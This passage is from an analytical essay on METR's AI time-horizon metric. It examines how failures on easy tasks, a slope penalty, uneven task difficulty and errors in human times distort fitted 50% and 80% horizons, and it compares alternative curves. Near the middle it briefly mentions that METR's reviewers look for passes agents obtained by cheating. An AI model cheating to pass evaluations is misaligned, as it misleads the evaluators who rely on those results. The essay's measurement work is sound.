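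In its March 2026 post on modelling assumptions, METR explains that a few failures on tasks that should be trivial can flatten the whole curve, even at 12 hours, where those tasks provide almost no evidence about the agent's ability. A shallow curve could also be accurate, if the agent often fails easy tasks and often succeeds at hard ones.

### The cost of a confident miss

METR fits the curve by maximising the likelihood, which is the same as minimising the log-loss. Each result adds a loss equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it, multiplied by the task's weight. If the curve predicts a 50 percent chance of failure and the agent fails, the loss before weighting is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If the curve predicts a 0.1 percent chance of failure and the agent fails, it is −log 0.001, or 6.9, about ten times as much.

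Even occasional failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve. METR gives the example of tasks on which the curve predicts 99.9 percent success and the agent achieves 90 percent. The average loss is 0.69 per task, about the same as for predicting a coin flip at 50 percent. Predicting 90 percent success instead would cut the loss to 0.33. But the curve has only two parameters, so lowering its predictions for short tasks also changes its predictions for longer ones. To predict more failures on one-minute tasks without predicting many more on eight-hour tasks, the curve has to be flatter.

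Suppose a suite has 20 tasks of one minute, 20 of one hour and 20 of eight hours, all with equal weight. An agent attempts each task once and passes 18 of the one-hour tasks and 12 of the eight-hour tasks. The table shows how the fit changes if the agent fails zero, one or two of the one-minute tasks.

| One-minute tasks failed | Slope | Predicted success at 1 minute | At 1 hour | At 8 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
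| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 20 | 0.91 | 99.8% | 91% | 60% | 12 h | 2 h 40 min |
| 1 of 20 | 0.48 | 97.3% | 83% | 64% | 28 h | 1 h 34 min |
| 2 of 20 | 0.32 | 93.5% | 80% | 67% | 73 h | 56 min |

One failed one-minute task more than doubles the 50% horizon, although the results on the longer tasks are the same. Under the curve in the top row, that failure has a probability of about 0.25 percent and would add 6.0 units to the loss. Under the flatter curve, it adds 3.6. The flatter curve fits the other 59 tasks less well, but this adds only 0.9 units in total, so its overall loss is lower.

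This example exaggerates the problem because it has only three task lengths. METR's suite has tasks of many lengths, and the mid-length ones limit how far the curve can flatten.

The bootstrap captures some of the resulting uncertainty. If we redraw the 20 one-minute tasks, the failed one is missing from 36 percent of replicates and appears at least twice in 26 percent. A single easy task can therefore spread the bootstrapped horizons from about 12 hours to more than 70, which widens the interval but doesn't correct the estimate.

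### Better results, shorter horizon

Alex Barry, who wrote the March post for METR, tested the effect on Claude Opus 4.6's results. He counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success and fitted the curve again. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours. These horizons imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.95.

The predictions below follow from the rounded horizons.

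| Human time | Actual results | All tasks under 15 minutes passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 2 hours | 74% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The 50% horizon falls even though the results are strictly better, because it depends on where the curve crosses 50 percent as well as on how many tasks the agent passes. The curve for Opus 4.6 crosses at 12 hours, where METR has few tasks, so the crossing point depends heavily on the slope. Without the easy failures, the curve can be steeper, and a steeper curve falls to 50 percent sooner.

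The 9-hour figure shows that about a quarter of the 12-hour estimate depends on tasks a person finishes in under 15 minutes. It isn't a corrected horizon, because Barry got it by counting real failures as passes. Curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks also tend to give recent agents shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons.

### Where the curve pivots

On a log-odds scale, each agent's curve is a straight line that slopes down to the right. METR's fit always makes the weighted total of predicted passes equal the weighted total of actual passes. If something flattens the line while the results stay the same, the line has to move down on the left and up on the right to keep these totals equal, pivoting around a point in between.

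The pivot is roughly in the middle of the tasks whose results are uncertain. Tasks that the agent is almost certain to pass or fail have little influence on its location, because their predicted success rates barely change when the curve shifts.

Adding an easy failure changes the results slightly, but the curve moves in nearly the same way. In the invented suite, the curves with no easy failures and with one easy failure cross at about 5 hours, where both predict 70 percent success. The curve with the easy failure is flatter, so it is higher for tasks longer than this, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon, and lower for shorter tasks, which shortens the 80 percent horizon. The same happens with Barry's two curves for Opus 4.6, which cross between 5 and 6 hours at a success rate of about 61 percent.

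For a weaker agent, the 50% horizon gets shorter instead of longer. Suppose an agent passes all the one-minute tasks, half of the one-hour tasks and 2 of the 20 eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 65 minutes and its 80% horizon is 20 minutes. If it fails one of the one-minute tasks, the horizons fall to 49 minutes and just under 10 minutes. The curves fitted with and without that failure cross at about two hours, where the predicted success rate is only 31%. The 50% horizon is shorter than two hours, so flattening the curve reduces it.

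Between these cases, when the pivot is close to 50 percent, flattening hardly affects the 50% horizon. This explains why Opus 4.6 was the only agent whose 50% horizon fell substantially in Barry's test. METR thinks this was probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. An agent with a two-hour horizon fails many longer tasks, and those failures keep its 50% horizon about the same when the slope changes.

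### The penalty before March 2026

Until 3 March 2026, METR's own fitting procedure also flattened the curves. Instead of maximising only the likelihood, it maximised this quantity for each agent:

$$C \sum_i w_i \big[\, S_i \log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big] - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

The sum is the usual measure of how well the curve fits, and the last term subtracts the square of the slope. A slope of 1 lowers the total by 1, while a slope of 0.6 lowers it by 0.36. The curve with the highest total was therefore always slightly flatter than the curve that fits the results best.

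Statisticians often use such penalties to stop estimates from becoming extreme when there is little data, as in the small bootstrap example where some replicates had no best slope. But this penalty pulls the slope towards zero, and a slope of zero would mean that task length makes no difference to success. METR now says that pulling slopes towards zero was not well motivated.

The strength of the penalty depends on the scale of the weights. As METR defines them, the weights of 79 families add up to at least 79, and a penalty below 1 would hardly matter next to 10 times that sum. METR's code probably rescales the weights first, since removing the penalty changed some horizons by up to 20 percent.

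Which horizons changed depends on where the curve pivots. The penalty lengthened the 50% horizons of strong agents, shortened those of weak ones and had less effect on those in between. It also generally shortened the 80% horizons. METR reports that the correction affected earlier agents' 80% horizons more than their 50% horizons. For a weaker agent, the pivot is lower on the curve and further from the 80% point, so a change in slope moves that point more.

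In the original study, Kwa and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty over a twentyfold range, along with the task weights, and found that the trend in horizons was not sensitive to these choices. This is consistent with the later correction, because they were checking the trend, and their strongest agent, o3, had a horizon of under two hours, well within the suite's range of task lengths. For Opus 4.6, whose horizon was near the top of a larger suite's range, the penalty raised the estimate from 12 hours to about 14.5.

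METR corrected the mistake by raising $C$ from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The curve for Opus 4.6 was still shallow, and when Barry removed the easy failures, the model's 50% horizon fell by another three hours.

### Both ends share one slope

Kwa points out in a January note for METR that better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. They raise the right side of the curve, so the slope becomes shallower and the left side falls. Barry's test shows a similar effect from the other end of the curve, with better results on short tasks lowering the 50% horizon.

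METR's December 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 may be a real example. The model's 50% horizon was the longest METR had published, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In its announcement, which appears in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, METR attributes the flatter curve to Opus 4.5 doing particularly well on longer tasks.

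A commenter in that discussion suspected that failures on short tasks were the cause instead. Grok 4, which previously had the largest ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, had failed tasks of 2 seconds, 2 minutes and 2 hours in odd ways, while GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed every task under a minute. The commenter wondered whether Opus 4.5 would have had a much longer 80% horizon if it had also passed all of those tasks, though its 50% horizon could in theory have been shorter. Three months later, Barry's test found this combination of a longer 80% horizon and a shorter 50% horizon for Opus 4.6.

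Either explanation would produce a shallow slope, so we can't tell from the two published horizons which is right. But according to the commenter, Opus 4.5 passed about a quarter of the tasks of 2 to 4 hours and about half of those of 4 to 16 hours. The fitted curve can only fall as tasks get longer, so the closest it can get to that rise is a shallow slope. METR's explanation is therefore at least partly right, but failures on very easy tasks could also have contributed.

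Another commenter suggested that the 80% horizon, which had stayed at around 30 minutes while the 50% horizon climbed, might show what kind of progress agents were making. That inference is risky because the fitted curve uses one slope for all task lengths. An agent could improve at every task length and still get a shorter 80% horizon if it improved much more on the long tasks.

### What the easy failures may be

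Because the whole curve has one slope, broken short tasks can distort the 50% horizon as well as horizons at higher success rates. It therefore matters whether failures on easy tasks come from the agent or from the tasks and their scoring.

The shortest tasks are probably not the main problem. METR found that dropping the SWAA tasks, which all take less than a minute, changes the horizons by less than 10 percent. In the original study, GPT-4 and the later agents tested on SWAA passed 97 to 100 percent of those tasks, while METR's employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95 percent. Most of the change in Barry's test must then come from tasks of roughly 1 to 15 minutes, which belong to HCAST.

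Kwa and colleagues noticed that success rates drop sharply from SWAA to HCAST. The version of GPT-3.5 they tested passed 95 percent of SWAA but 1 percent of HCAST. HCAST tasks are longer, but they also require different skills. In SWAA, the agent only has to answer a question, while in HCAST it has to run commands, work with files and submit a result. The fitted curve measures a task's difficulty only by human time, so any difficulty added by this change appears as an effect of task length.

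Some failures are clearly the agent's fault. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by GPT-4 and 32 by o1. In 12 of the GPT-4 attempts, the agent repeated an action that wasn't working. In 16 of the o1 attempts, it abandoned the task or submitted an answer without checking it. GPT-4o, asked to find the tallest building in the world in 1972, looked only at buildings completed that year. An agent can make mistakes like these on a task of any length. We can't tell from these examples how often they happen on short tasks, though, and the agents are now old.

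Faulty tasks may also cause some of these failures. TH1.1 left out some tasks known to be faulty, but according to METR's results page, tasks sometimes still need fixing during an evaluation. Before the main run, METR tries each new agent on a small, separate set of tasks and adjusts the software to prevent spurious failures. This check could miss a problem that affects only tasks in the main suite.

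Scoring can also create failures on easy tasks. METR's reviewers look for passes that an agent got by cheating. The results page doesn't describe a similar search for failures that should have been passes, although METR does check whether the agent could process enough text to finish. Stricter scoring can lengthen a strong agent's horizon if it changes a cheated pass on an easy task to a failure. In the invented suite, changing one such pass would raise the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 28.

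Repeated attempts could help distinguish these causes. If many agents fail the same three-minute task every time, the task or its scoring is probably faulty. If one agent fails it once in six attempts and the others always pass, the agent probably made a mistake. Anyone could look for these patterns in METR's raw data, but the March post doesn't break down failures on easy tasks this way.

The right fix depends on why the agent failed the easy task. If the task was faulty, METR should repair or remove it, but a genuine mistake should lower the agent's 80% horizon. Neither kind of failure should raise the agent's 50% horizon by several hours.

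## Do uncertain human times and uneven task difficulty also flatten the curve?

A curve can also be shallow because tasks that take people equally long are not equally hard for an agent, or because some of METR's human times are wrong. These two causes can produce exactly the same results.

An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1 passes 80 percent of ordinary 15-minute tasks. If half the tasks are as hard for the agent as ordinary tasks four times as long, and the other half are as easy as ordinary tasks a quarter as long, it passes 50 percent of the hard 15-minute tasks and 94 percent of the easy ones, or 72 percent on average. On four-hour tasks, its average is 28 percent instead of 20. The averages fall more slowly with task length than the success rate on either kind of task, and a logistic curve fitted to them has a slope of about 0.7.

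This shallow curve is correct. Someone who gives the agent a random 15-minute task should expect it to succeed 72 percent of the time.

Suppose instead that all tasks are equally hard for their length, but METR has the wrong human times. Half of the tasks listed at 15 minutes really take people an hour, the other half take just under 4 minutes, and the times listed for other tasks are off by the same factors. METR would get the same passes and failures and fit the same curve. This time the curve would be wrong, because the agent passes 80 percent of the tasks that really take a person 15 minutes. The agents' results can't show which of the two explanations is right, so METR would need separate evidence about how accurate the human times are.

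### How difficulty spread lowers the slope

The size of the flattening depends on the difficulty spread, which is how much tasks of the same human time differ in difficulty for agents. Suppose an agent's log-odds of passing a task are

$$\beta\,(\log h - \log t - \varepsilon)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the task's extra difficulty compared with an average task of its length. Over all tasks of that length, $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $s$. If $s$ is 0.69, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard as an average task twice as long.

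METR's curve describes the agent's average success rate at each length, so we need to average over $\varepsilon$. This average has no exact formula, but we can approximate it well because the logistic curve $\sigma(x)$ is nearly identical to the probability that a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.7 is less than $x$. We can therefore treat the agent as passing whenever $\beta(\log h - \log t)$ is larger than the sum of two random numbers, one for luck, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and one for the task's extra difficulty, with a standard deviation of $\beta s$.

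The variances of independent random numbers add up, so the sum has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.7^2 + \beta^2 s^2}$ instead of 1.7. This stretches the curve horizontally and divides its slope by the same factor:

$$\beta_{\text{average}} \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\beta^2 s^2}}$$

The 0.35 is $1/1.7^2$. The 50% horizon stays the same, because harder and easier tasks balance out at that point, but the 80% horizon gets shorter. The table shows the effect on an agent whose slope is 1 on tasks of equal difficulty.

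| Difficulty spread $s$ | A task one standard deviation harder is as hard as one | Average slope | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | equally long | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.69 | 2 times as long | 0.93 | 4.5 |
| 1.55 | 4.7 times as long | 0.74 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 7.4 times as long | 0.65 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 20 times as long | 0.49 | 17 |

The third row uses the spread from the reanalysis of METR's data by Jonas Moss, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026).

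A spread in difficulty can make the curve shallow even if luck plays no part. If an agent always passes the tasks it can do and always fails the others, its curve for tasks of equal difficulty is a vertical drop, but its average curve has a slope of only about $1.7/s$, or 0.85 for a spread of 2. GPT-5 comes fairly close to this, since it passed every attempt or failed every attempt on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

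Moss's spread of 1.55 is too small to fully explain Claude Opus 4.6's slope of 0.6, because even with that spread, the slope for tasks of equal difficulty would have to be about 0.7. But Moss's figure covers only how hard tasks are for agents in general. An agent can also be unusually good or bad at a particular task, as Opus 4.6 was on RE-Bench, and these differences flatten its curve in the same way.

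### How errors in human times move the horizon

An error in a human time puts a task in the wrong place on the horizontal axis. Tasks listed at the same length then have different true lengths, which flattens the curve just as uneven difficulty does. But errors in human times can also change the 50% horizon.

The second effect comes from the fact that tasks with very long listed times are disproportionately tasks whose times are too long. Suppose the logarithms of the true human times follow a bell curve around $m$ with a standard deviation of $d$, and the errors in them have a standard deviation of $u$. Among tasks listed at length $t$, the average of the true log times is not $\log t$ but

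$$m + k\,(\log t - m), \qquad k = \frac{d^2}{d^2 + u^2}$$

Since $k$ is less than 1, the true times are on average closer to the middle of the suite than the listed ones. Putting this into the agent's curve gives a slope of

$$\beta_{\text{fit}} \approx \frac{k\,\beta}{\sqrt{1 + 0.35\,\beta^2 k u^2}}$$

Statisticians call this weakening of a slope by measurement error attenuation. The fitted curve crosses 50 percent where the average true log time equals $\log h$, which happens at

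$$\log h_{\text{fit}} = m + (\log h - m)\left(1 + \frac{u^2}{d^2}\right)$$

The errors push every horizon away from the middle of the suite, and they push distant horizons the most. If $u$ is 1.05 and $d$ is 3, distances from the middle, measured in doublings, grow by 12 percent. A horizon two doublings above the middle is then 18 percent too long, and a horizon four doublings above it is 40 percent too long.

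METR's task lengths don't follow a bell curve, and the suite stops abruptly at 30 hours. An invented suite shows the effect of such a cutoff. It has 40 tasks at each true length of 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours. Half of the listed times are right, a quarter are four times the true length, and a quarter are a quarter of the true length. Two agents, each with a true slope of 1, attempt all the tasks.

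| | True 50% horizon | Fitted 50% horizon | True 80% horizon | Fitted 80% horizon | Fitted slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent in the middle of the suite | 2 h | 2 h | 30 min | 16 min | 0.69 |
| Agent at the end of the suite | 16 h | 34 h | 4 h | 3 h 49 min | 0.63 |

For the agent in the middle, errors in the two directions cancel out at the 50% horizon, but the flatter slope cuts the 80% horizon almost in half. For the stronger agent, the 50% horizon more than doubles, while the 80% horizon hardly changes.

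The stronger agent's horizon more than doubles because the suite has no real 64-hour tasks. The ten tasks listed at 64 hours are really 16-hour tasks, and the agent passes half of them. If the suite included real 64-hour tasks, some of them would be listed at 16 hours. The agent would fail most of those, which would pull the curve back down.

### How wrong are METR's human times?

Alex Barry estimated the size of these errors in the March 2026 post for METR. For the measured times, he compared people's times on tasks that at least two people had completed. He treated each person's time as the task's true length multiplied by a random factor that varied by the same amount for every task. About 80 percent of single attempts fell within a factor of three of the true length.

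Averaging several attempts reduces the error. On a log scale, Barry's standard deviation for one attempt is 0.78. Averaging four successful attempts halves it to 0.39, so 80 percent of the averages should be within a factor of about 1.6.

To check the experts' estimates, Barry used tasks that experts had estimated and people later completed successfully. He found that 80 percent of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.05. That is about the same size as the errors in the invented suite. An estimate is therefore less reliable than the time of one person who completes the task. This matters most for the longest tasks, where METR relies mainly on estimates.

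The errors in those estimates may be even larger than Barry's figure. He could check estimates only for tasks that somebody later completed, but many tasks have only an estimate because everyone who tried them failed.

### Removing the errors by adding more

Nobody can take the errors out of the human times without timing more people. But it is easy to add more errors and see what happens. Barry used this idea to estimate what the horizons would be without errors, with a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate):

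1. Choose an amount of extra error, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the extra errors have the same variance as the errors already in the data.
2. Multiply each human time by a random factor. The variance of its logarithm is $\lambda \times 0.78^2/n$ for a task with $n$ successful human attempts and $\lambda \times 1.05^2$ for a task with an expert's estimate. The SWAA times, which hardly affect the result, stay the same.
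3. Do this 200 times for each value of $\lambda$, and fit the agent's curve to each of the altered datasets.
4. Fit a trend of the form $h_\lambda = h\,e^{c\lambda}$ to the resulting horizons, where $h$ is the horizon from the unaltered data.
5. Extend the trend back to $\lambda = -1$, which gives $h\,e^{-c}$.

The total variance of the errors is proportional to $1 + \lambda$, so human times have no error at $\lambda = -1$. If human times follow a bell curve on a log scale, the 50% horizon follows this exponential trend, because the shift in $\log h_{\text{fit}}$ is proportional to the variance of the errors. The times in METR's suite are not distributed so regularly, so the trend is only an assumption there.

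For Claude Opus 4.6, the method lowers the 50% horizon by 36 percent, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raises the 80% horizon by 9 percent, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The drop in the 50% horizon implies that $c$ is about 0.45, so doubling the variance of the errors would lengthen the fitted 50% horizon to almost 19 hours.

Results for other agents resemble those from the invented suite. Barry found that errors in human times had little effect on the 50% horizons of agents that preceded Claude Opus 4.5, but made the 80% horizons of agents in general too short.

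Barry warns against relying on the exact numbers. When he added errors as large as the existing ones, the 95% range of the Opus 4.6 horizons ran from no change to a 150 percent increase. Reversing a 150 percent increase would take a 60 percent reduction, and Barry says he can't rule out any reduction between 0 and 60 percent. For the 80% horizon, he can't rule out any increase between 0 and 50 percent. The method also assumes that his error estimates are right and that the trend continues in a direction where there are no data.

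He repeated the adjustment with three other curves that also give a 50% horizon. The four adjusted horizons for Opus 4.6 are close together, between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. One of the curves uses the same slope for all agents, and the adjustment lowers its horizon by only 6 percent. This is probably because other agents' results mostly determine the shared slope, so errors in the longest tasks can't flatten the curve for Opus 4.6 as much. If so, most of the 36 percent reduction for METR's standard curve comes from the slope.

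Using only METR's private tasks and adjusting for the errors gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. This is less than half the published estimate but just inside the published interval of 5 to 66 hours.

Barry also tried a much simpler method, capping every human time at 8 hours. This reduced the 50% horizons of recent agents by 10 to 15 percent and had less effect on the 80% horizons and on older agents. Some horizons remained above 8 hours even though no task was then counted as longer than that. Barry concludes that the long horizons do not come from a few wildly exaggerated times.

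The cap is a crude test, because it changes correct times along with wrong ones. Barry believes that several of the tasks really take 8 hours or more, and shortening those makes the horizon too short. The cap also doesn't correct a two-hour task listed at six hours. It therefore can't replace the SIMEX estimate, but it shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on whether the longest tasks take 10 hours or 30.

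### Errors that affect every task

Random errors can shift a horizon near the end of the suite, but errors in the same direction shift every horizon. On 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler published a reanalysis that covers both. It treats each human time as uncertain and carries this uncertainty through to the horizons and the doubling time. It also accounts for the fact that METR often has only a few attempts per task, that some people failed, and that some tasks have only an estimated time.

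The confidence intervals widen by only 14 percent, because METR's bootstrap already captures part of the random error. Only their width changes, so this doesn't conflict with Barry's finding that errors can make the estimate itself too high.

ErnestScribbler then considered a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people, which would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's equation contains only the ratio of the horizon to the human time, so if every human time is 2.3 times too long, every horizon is too. Barry's standard deviation of 0.78 gives nearly the same factor, $e^{0.78} = 2.2$. This is how much the horizons would change if the people METR hired were all one standard deviation faster or slower than the professionals it had in mind. It isn't an estimate of how far off METR's times are.

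Taking failed human attempts into account raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. If someone works on a task for three hours and fails, that is some evidence that the task takes longer than three hours, but METR leaves this evidence out. METR did make a similar correction in its July 2025 comparison of domains. It divided the human times for OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, by the human success rate of 72 percent, which made them 38 percent longer.

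ErnestScribbler's correction is too large if many people gave up because of METR's payment scheme rather than because the task was hard.

For Opus 4.6, this correction and Barry's would partly cancel. Lowering 12 hours by 36 percent and then raising the result by 28 to 47 percent gives about 10 to 11 hours. This assumes that the two corrections are independent and that the range applies to Opus 4.6. Nobody has checked either assumption.

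The doubling time is much less sensitive. It changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations, because shared errors don't change the slope of the trend. An error that depends on task length would change it. For example, METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. The listed times of long tasks would then be too short compared with those of short tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this with the public data and has asked METR for the data needed.

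### Are the 80% horizons ten times too long?

In February 2026, Moss claimed that METR's 80% horizons overstate what agents can do by roughly a factor of ten, because METR's method ignores difficulty spread. The argument starts from two possible meanings of an 80% horizon:

- The typical horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80 percent chance on a task of average difficulty for its length.
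- The marginal horizon is the length at which the agent passes 80 percent of attempts on randomly chosen tasks.

The marginal horizon is shorter than the typical one. At high success rates, a hard task lowers the average more than an equally unusual easy task raises it, because the agent's chance on the easy task can't exceed 100%. In the example at the beginning of this section, the typical 80% horizon is 15 minutes, but the agent passes 72% of all 15-minute tasks. Its marginal 80% horizon is just under 9 minutes.

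Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, since a user can't tell in advance which tasks are hard for their length. Barry and another METR researcher agreed. The disagreement was about which of the two METR calculates. Moss originally thought it was roughly the typical one. To get the marginal horizon, Moss fitted a statistical model with a separate difficulty for each task and averaged over these difficulties. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this gave a typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's 15 minutes.

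Barry replied that METR's method already comes close to the marginal horizon. METR fits one curve to all attempts on all tasks, hard and easy, so the shape of the curve already reflects the spread in difficulty. A statistical model with a separate difficulty for each task needs an extra step to average over those difficulties.

Suppose the suite in the example has equally many tasks of just under 4 minutes, 15 minutes, 1 hour, 4 hours and 16 hours, again half hard and half easy. Fitting METR's curve to the pooled results, without information about which tasks are hard, gives an 80% horizon of 9.1 minutes. This is close to the exact marginal horizon of 8.6 minutes and well below the typical horizon of 15 minutes.

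The same should hold for a bell-shaped spread. The flattening formula approximates the average of many logistic curves with a single logistic curve that has a smaller slope, and METR's fit can match that slope because it estimates the slope from the data. The approximation is accurate to within about two percentage points of success at any task length. Nguyen and Fithian, who also define a horizon by averaging over tasks, point out that METR's fit wrongly treats attempts as independent, but that this doesn't necessarily make the fitted curve wrong.

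Moss has since accepted that it was wrong to say METR calculates the typical horizon, but still doubts that it calculates the marginal one, because that would require explicitly averaging over the difficulties. The test suggests that explicit averaging isn't necessary as long as the average curve is nearly logistic.

A rough calculation also suggests that difficulty spread alone can't produce a factor of ten. METR's 50% horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moss's typical 80% horizon of 21 minutes imply a slope of about 1.3 for tasks of average difficulty. A spread of 1.55 reduces that slope to about 0.84, which gives a marginal 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. This is close to METR's 15 minutes and far from Moss's 0.8 minutes.

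The rest of Moss's gap must have another cause, possibly that Moss's statistical model gives each task its own slope, as a standard exam model does. On a task with a very shallow slope, even a strong agent has a substantial chance of failing, and a few such tasks can bring the average success rate below 80 percent at very short task lengths.

Barry suspects that errors in the human times are another cause of the short marginal horizons. Moss estimated the difficulty spread from all the tasks, including those with only an expert's estimate of the human time. If an expert estimates that a ten-hour task takes two hours, it looks like a two-hour task that is unusually hard for agents. The estimated spread then includes errors in the human times as well as real differences in difficulty. Moss agrees that this could explain the short marginal horizons.

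Barry built a similar statistical model but used only tasks with measured human times to calculate the horizons. When he averaged over the spread in task difficulty, his 80% horizons for the leading agents were about twice as long as METR's. Part of the difference comes from his selection of tasks, which also made many of the 50% horizons longer. Most of his results were within the uncertainty.

The other METR researcher expects the true marginal 80% horizon to lie between METR's value and the typical one. Correcting the human times would make the curve steeper and lengthen METR's 80% horizon to the marginal one. Removing the real spread in difficulty as well would lengthen it further, to the typical horizon, but METR doesn't want to remove that spread. For what the researcher took to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes and Moss's typical one was about 110 minutes, so the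 marginal one would be between those. Moss's own estimate of the marginal horizon was 5 or 6 minutes.

The evidence is therefore against Moss's claim. METR's 80% horizons already reflect the variation in task difficulty, and errors in the human times probably make these horizons too short.

The choice between the two definitions still matters for forecasts. If Moss's trend continues at a steady exponential rate, agents reach a typical 80% horizon of one month in February 2029, but don't reach a marginal 80% horizon of one month until October 2030. Moss's very short marginal horizons probably make this gap too large.

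### Slopes on other benchmarks

If the slope depends on how much task difficulty varies, it should differ between kinds of work. METR's comparison of domains found large differences, with a much higher slope on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, than on METR's own suite. METR suspects that LiveCodeBench's hard problems are harder in other ways besides taking longer. That would make an agent's success fall quickly as human time rises, even if length is only part of the reason.

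METR's cut-off for excluding a benchmark corresponds to a slope of 0.36 per natural-log unit. Under the limit of $1.7/s$, a spread of $s = 4.7$ could produce that slope even without any luck. A task one standard deviation harder than average would then be as hard as an average task about 100 times as long. You could tell very little from a horizon calculated on such tasks about whether an agent can do any particular one of them.

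In the excluded video benchmarks, most of a long video may be irrelevant to the question, so METR tested GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that contain the answer. Doubling the length of the relevant parts lowered the success rate by only 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a drop of 2.1 points to a rise of 0.3. According to METR, this is because answering a question about a longer video doesn't require more steps.

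Price was no better as a measure of difficulty. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, METR found no significant relationship between a job's price and whether o1 could do it. This surprised METR because the jobs resemble the tasks in its own suite.

The slope can also change as agents improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, human time seemed to predict success well for GPT-4 Turbo but poorly for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, although METR cautions that the data are noisy. When an agent answers almost everything correctly, a large share of its remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key, which have little to do with how long a question takes a person. METR listed this as one possible reason for the low slope of another strong agent, o3-mini.

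In July 2025, METR found no such decline on its own suite, where slopes were similar for weak and strong agents. Since then, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 have had slopes of about 0.6 per natural-log unit, compared with an earlier average of about 0.87. This could be the start of the same decline, as faulty tasks and wrong human times make up a growing share of the results that don't fit the curve. But both agents were unusually good at some of the longest tasks, so part of the change may be real.

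Human time may predict AI success even less well outside software. Mertens and colleagues studied a broad range of economically relevant tasks in 2026 and, according to Nguyen and Fithian, found that human time was a poor predictor of AI success. On such tasks, the curve would be shallow even if human times were known exactly, and a small change in success rates would move the horizon a long way. Nguyen and Fithian note that a single scale of difficulty can still be useful. Agents can be compared by the difficulty of the tasks they pass, but not in hours of human work.

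## Would a different curve fit the results better?

METR's curve assumes that an agent's log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of human time, and that each agent has its own slope. The data don't require either assumption. In the March 2026 post for METR, Alex Barry fitted eleven other curves to the same results, mostly to find ones that a few failures on very easy tasks couldn't distort. He found that for Claude Opus 4.6, the agent most sensitive to the choice of curve, reasonable curves give 50% horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 and 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about 2. Most of the alternatives give recent agents shorter 50% horizons and longer 80% horizons than METR's curve does.

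### Barry's eleven curves

The smallest change keeps the logistic curve but gives all agents the same slope. Barry first pulled each agent's slope towards the average. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit kept improving as he pulled the slopes closer together, so he used a single shared slope. One agent's failures on easy tasks then have little influence on the slope, because it is fitted to every agent's results.

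Another version keeps the separate slopes but multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995. Barry took the idea from research on human reliability, which suggests that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 tries. The predicted chance of failure is then at least 0.5 percent on even the easiest task, so the loss from one failure can't exceed −log 0.005, or about 5.3. A variant also allows for correlation between attempts at the same task.

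The Cauchy curve replaces the logistic function with one that approaches 0 and 1 much more slowly:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan(x)$$

If an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour, the logistic curve through those two points predicts that it will fail 0.4% of one-minute tasks. The Cauchy curve through the same points predicts 5.8%, so an occasional failure on a one-minute task hardly affects the Cauchy fit.

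The Weibull curve comes from survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail:

$$p = e^{-(t/s)^k}$$

Here $s$ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape parameter $k$ sets how quickly it falls. Unlike the logistic curve, this curve isn't symmetrical around the 50% horizon.

Barry also fitted the logistic and Cauchy curves by least squares instead of maximum likelihood. Under least squares, a failure where the curve predicted 99.9 percent success counts four times as much as one where it predicted 50 percent, instead of ten times as much under maximum likelihood.

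The remaining four methods don't assume any formula for the whole curve:

- Local linear regression uses the nearest half of the data for each task length and gives closer tasks more weight.
- A monotone spline is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces, with the condition that it never rises as tasks get longer. Barry's had 15 knots, the points where the pieces meet.
- Isotonic regression also never rises, but it doesn't have to be smooth. If an agent passes 60 percent of one-hour tasks and 70 percent of two-hour tasks, this method replaces both rates with their average.
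- A rolling average takes the success rate over all tasks within a factor of two of each length.

Local and rolling curves can follow the data closely, but they may not give a clear horizon because they can cross 50 percent several times or not at all. When Barry added random errors to the human times, some of the local fits for Opus 4.6 never crossed 50 percent.

### How far the horizons move

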